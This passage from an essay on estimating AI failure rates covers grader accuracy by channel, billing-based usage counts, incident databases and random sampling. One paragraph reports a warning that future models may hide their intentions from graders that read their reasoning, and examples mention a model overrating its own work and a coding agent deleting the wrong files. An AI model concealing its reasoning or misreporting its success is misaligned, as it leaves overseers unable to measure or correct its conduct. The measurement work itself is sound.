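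Grading errors distort subtraction most when they differ by channel. Suppose a grader catches 80 percent of failures in the chat app but only 40 percent in the missing channel, where the records are longer and harder to follow. If the true rates are 10 failures per 100,000 in the app and 50 in the missing channel, the grader measures 8 and 20, ignoring false alarms. With 60 percent of use in the app and 40 percent in the missing channel, the measured overall rate is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 20, or 12.8. Subtraction then gives a rate of 20 for the missing channel, with no sign that the true rate is 50.

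A grader can also become less reliable without anyone changing it. OpenAI's graders for dishonest conduct read the model's reasoning as well as its reply. Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason in ways that are harder to read or learn to hide their intentions. The measured failure rate could then fall because the grader had less evidence, even if the model's conduct stayed the same.

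Outsiders usually can't read that reasoning. When the team withheld it from the graders in its test on public chats, the average error of the forecasts for dishonest and similar conduct rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1. The difference was not statistically significant, so outside graders may lose less accuracy than one might fear, at least in chats.

### What a partial count could provide

The amount of use is the easiest thing to count. At the 2001 hearing, VNS's Ted Savaglio said early votes were "not as unknowable" as the discussion suggested, because officials in some places could say how many people had returned their ballots before the results came out. Forecasters could then weight those votes correctly, even if they still had to estimate how those people had voted.

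Similarly, AI developers can use their billing records to add up requests or tokens without reading any of the text. Publishing these totals by channel and by model would remove the kind of error that VNS made in Florida. If companies worry that rivals could learn from the figures, they could publish rounded percentages, which would be enough for most evaluators. Cloud companies could do the same.

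Counting failures requires a person or a program to read the conversations. Anthropic already has software that classifies them and shows researchers aggregate results. For the January 2026 edition of its index, Anthropic (2026) had Claude answer questions about anonymised transcripts from Claude.ai and the direct API, including how successful Claude had been. This comes close to counting one broad kind of failure in two channels, although a model may rate its own work too highly, and a successful task can still cause harm.

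In the June report, Anthropic rated how much autonomy people gave Claude on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork. About a third of the difference arose because people wanted a different mix of outputs in Claude Code, and the rest because they delegated more there when producing the same kind of output.

An evaluator who reweighted the chat and Cowork data to match Claude Code's outputs would therefore have closed only about a third of the gap in autonomy. That share might be quite different for failures such as invented facts. A developer could find out by running the same analysis with a failure grader in place of the autonomy rating, and could publish the results without releasing any conversations.

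Coverage would still be limited to traffic that the developer can read. For the rest, customers would have to report their own failures. Suppose companies with 60 percent of API traffic did so, and their failure rate was 30 per 100,000. If the other companies' products fail at most five times as often, the overall API rate lies between 18 and 78 per 100,000. That range is wide but useful if the limit of five is reasonable. It might not be, because companies with the worst records would have the most reason not to report.

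Public incident databases record some failures that developers can't see. The AI Incident Database, for example, collects reports of harm, many of them from the news, and accepts them regardless of the channel the system was running in. It depends on somebody noticing the harm and thinking it worth reporting, so a lost file is less likely to appear there than a harm that led to a lawsuit.

Such a collection can't provide a failure rate by itself, because it doesn't record how many tasks went well. Combined with a developer's usage figures, it can give a minimum rate. If a coding agent completed 10 million tasks in a month and investigators confirmed 200 cases in which it deleted the wrong files, the rate was at least 2 per 100,000. This holds only if the investigators have removed duplicate reports and made sure the agent was responsible.

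A random sample can set the upper limit. If an evaluator checked 30,000 of the agent's tasks at random and found no wrongful deletions, the rule of three would put the rate at no more than about 10 per 100,000. The rate would then probably be between 2 and 10 per 100,000, although nobody had counted every failure.
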